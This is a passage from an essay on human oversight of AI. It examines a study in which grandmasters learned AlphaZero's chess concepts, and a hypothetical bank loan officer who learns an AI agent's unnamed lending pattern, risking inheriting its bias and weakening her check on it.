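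| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves than usual. The study had no comparison group that could rule this out.

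If the result holds up, it shows a way around the argument but doesn't refute it, because the second step concerns reports in words and the grandmasters learned from examples. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That may be true of the concepts they taught, but they had selected concepts that could be taught, at least to another version of AlphaZero, and their pupils were among the best players in the world. The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts no human could learn, or whether a less expert overseer could learn any of them.

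The grandmasters may also have been unable to judge what they had learned. A puzzle counted as solved if they chose AlphaZero's move, so a player who found a better one would have lost a point. This scoring is reasonable because AlphaZero is so strong, but it measures agreement with AlphaZero. The grandmasters could explain some individual moves in ordinary terms, as when one noted that a queen move stopped an enemy knight and protected a pawn. But Schut and colleagues accept that it may not be clear what the examples of a concept have in common. The players may have acquired a skill without a premise they could state, as Polanyi's apprentices do.

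Suppose the developer used the same method to teach the loan officer the combination of pay dates, address gaps and turns of phrase that has no name in banking. She studies 40 files with the agent's decisions and can then predict its decisions on new ones. She now has the concept, and may feel that such applicants are unreliable. But if the agent learned the pattern from a coincidence in its training data, she has acquired its prejudice. Her approval would also be a weaker check than before, because she is more likely to agree with the agent.

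To judge the premise, the overseer needs evidence that does not come from the agent. A chess player can try an idea and see whether it wins. The bank could look at repayments, but it has no such record for the people it rejected. To fill that gap, it could lend to a random sample of applicants who fit the pattern and compare them with others who have the same debt. If they repay just as well, the premise is wrong, even if it has come to seem natural to her. If they default more often, the pattern does predict default, but it might still be a proxy for something the bank must not use, such as ethnicity. She can investigate that by looking at which applicants the pattern picks out, even if she never finds a name for the pattern.
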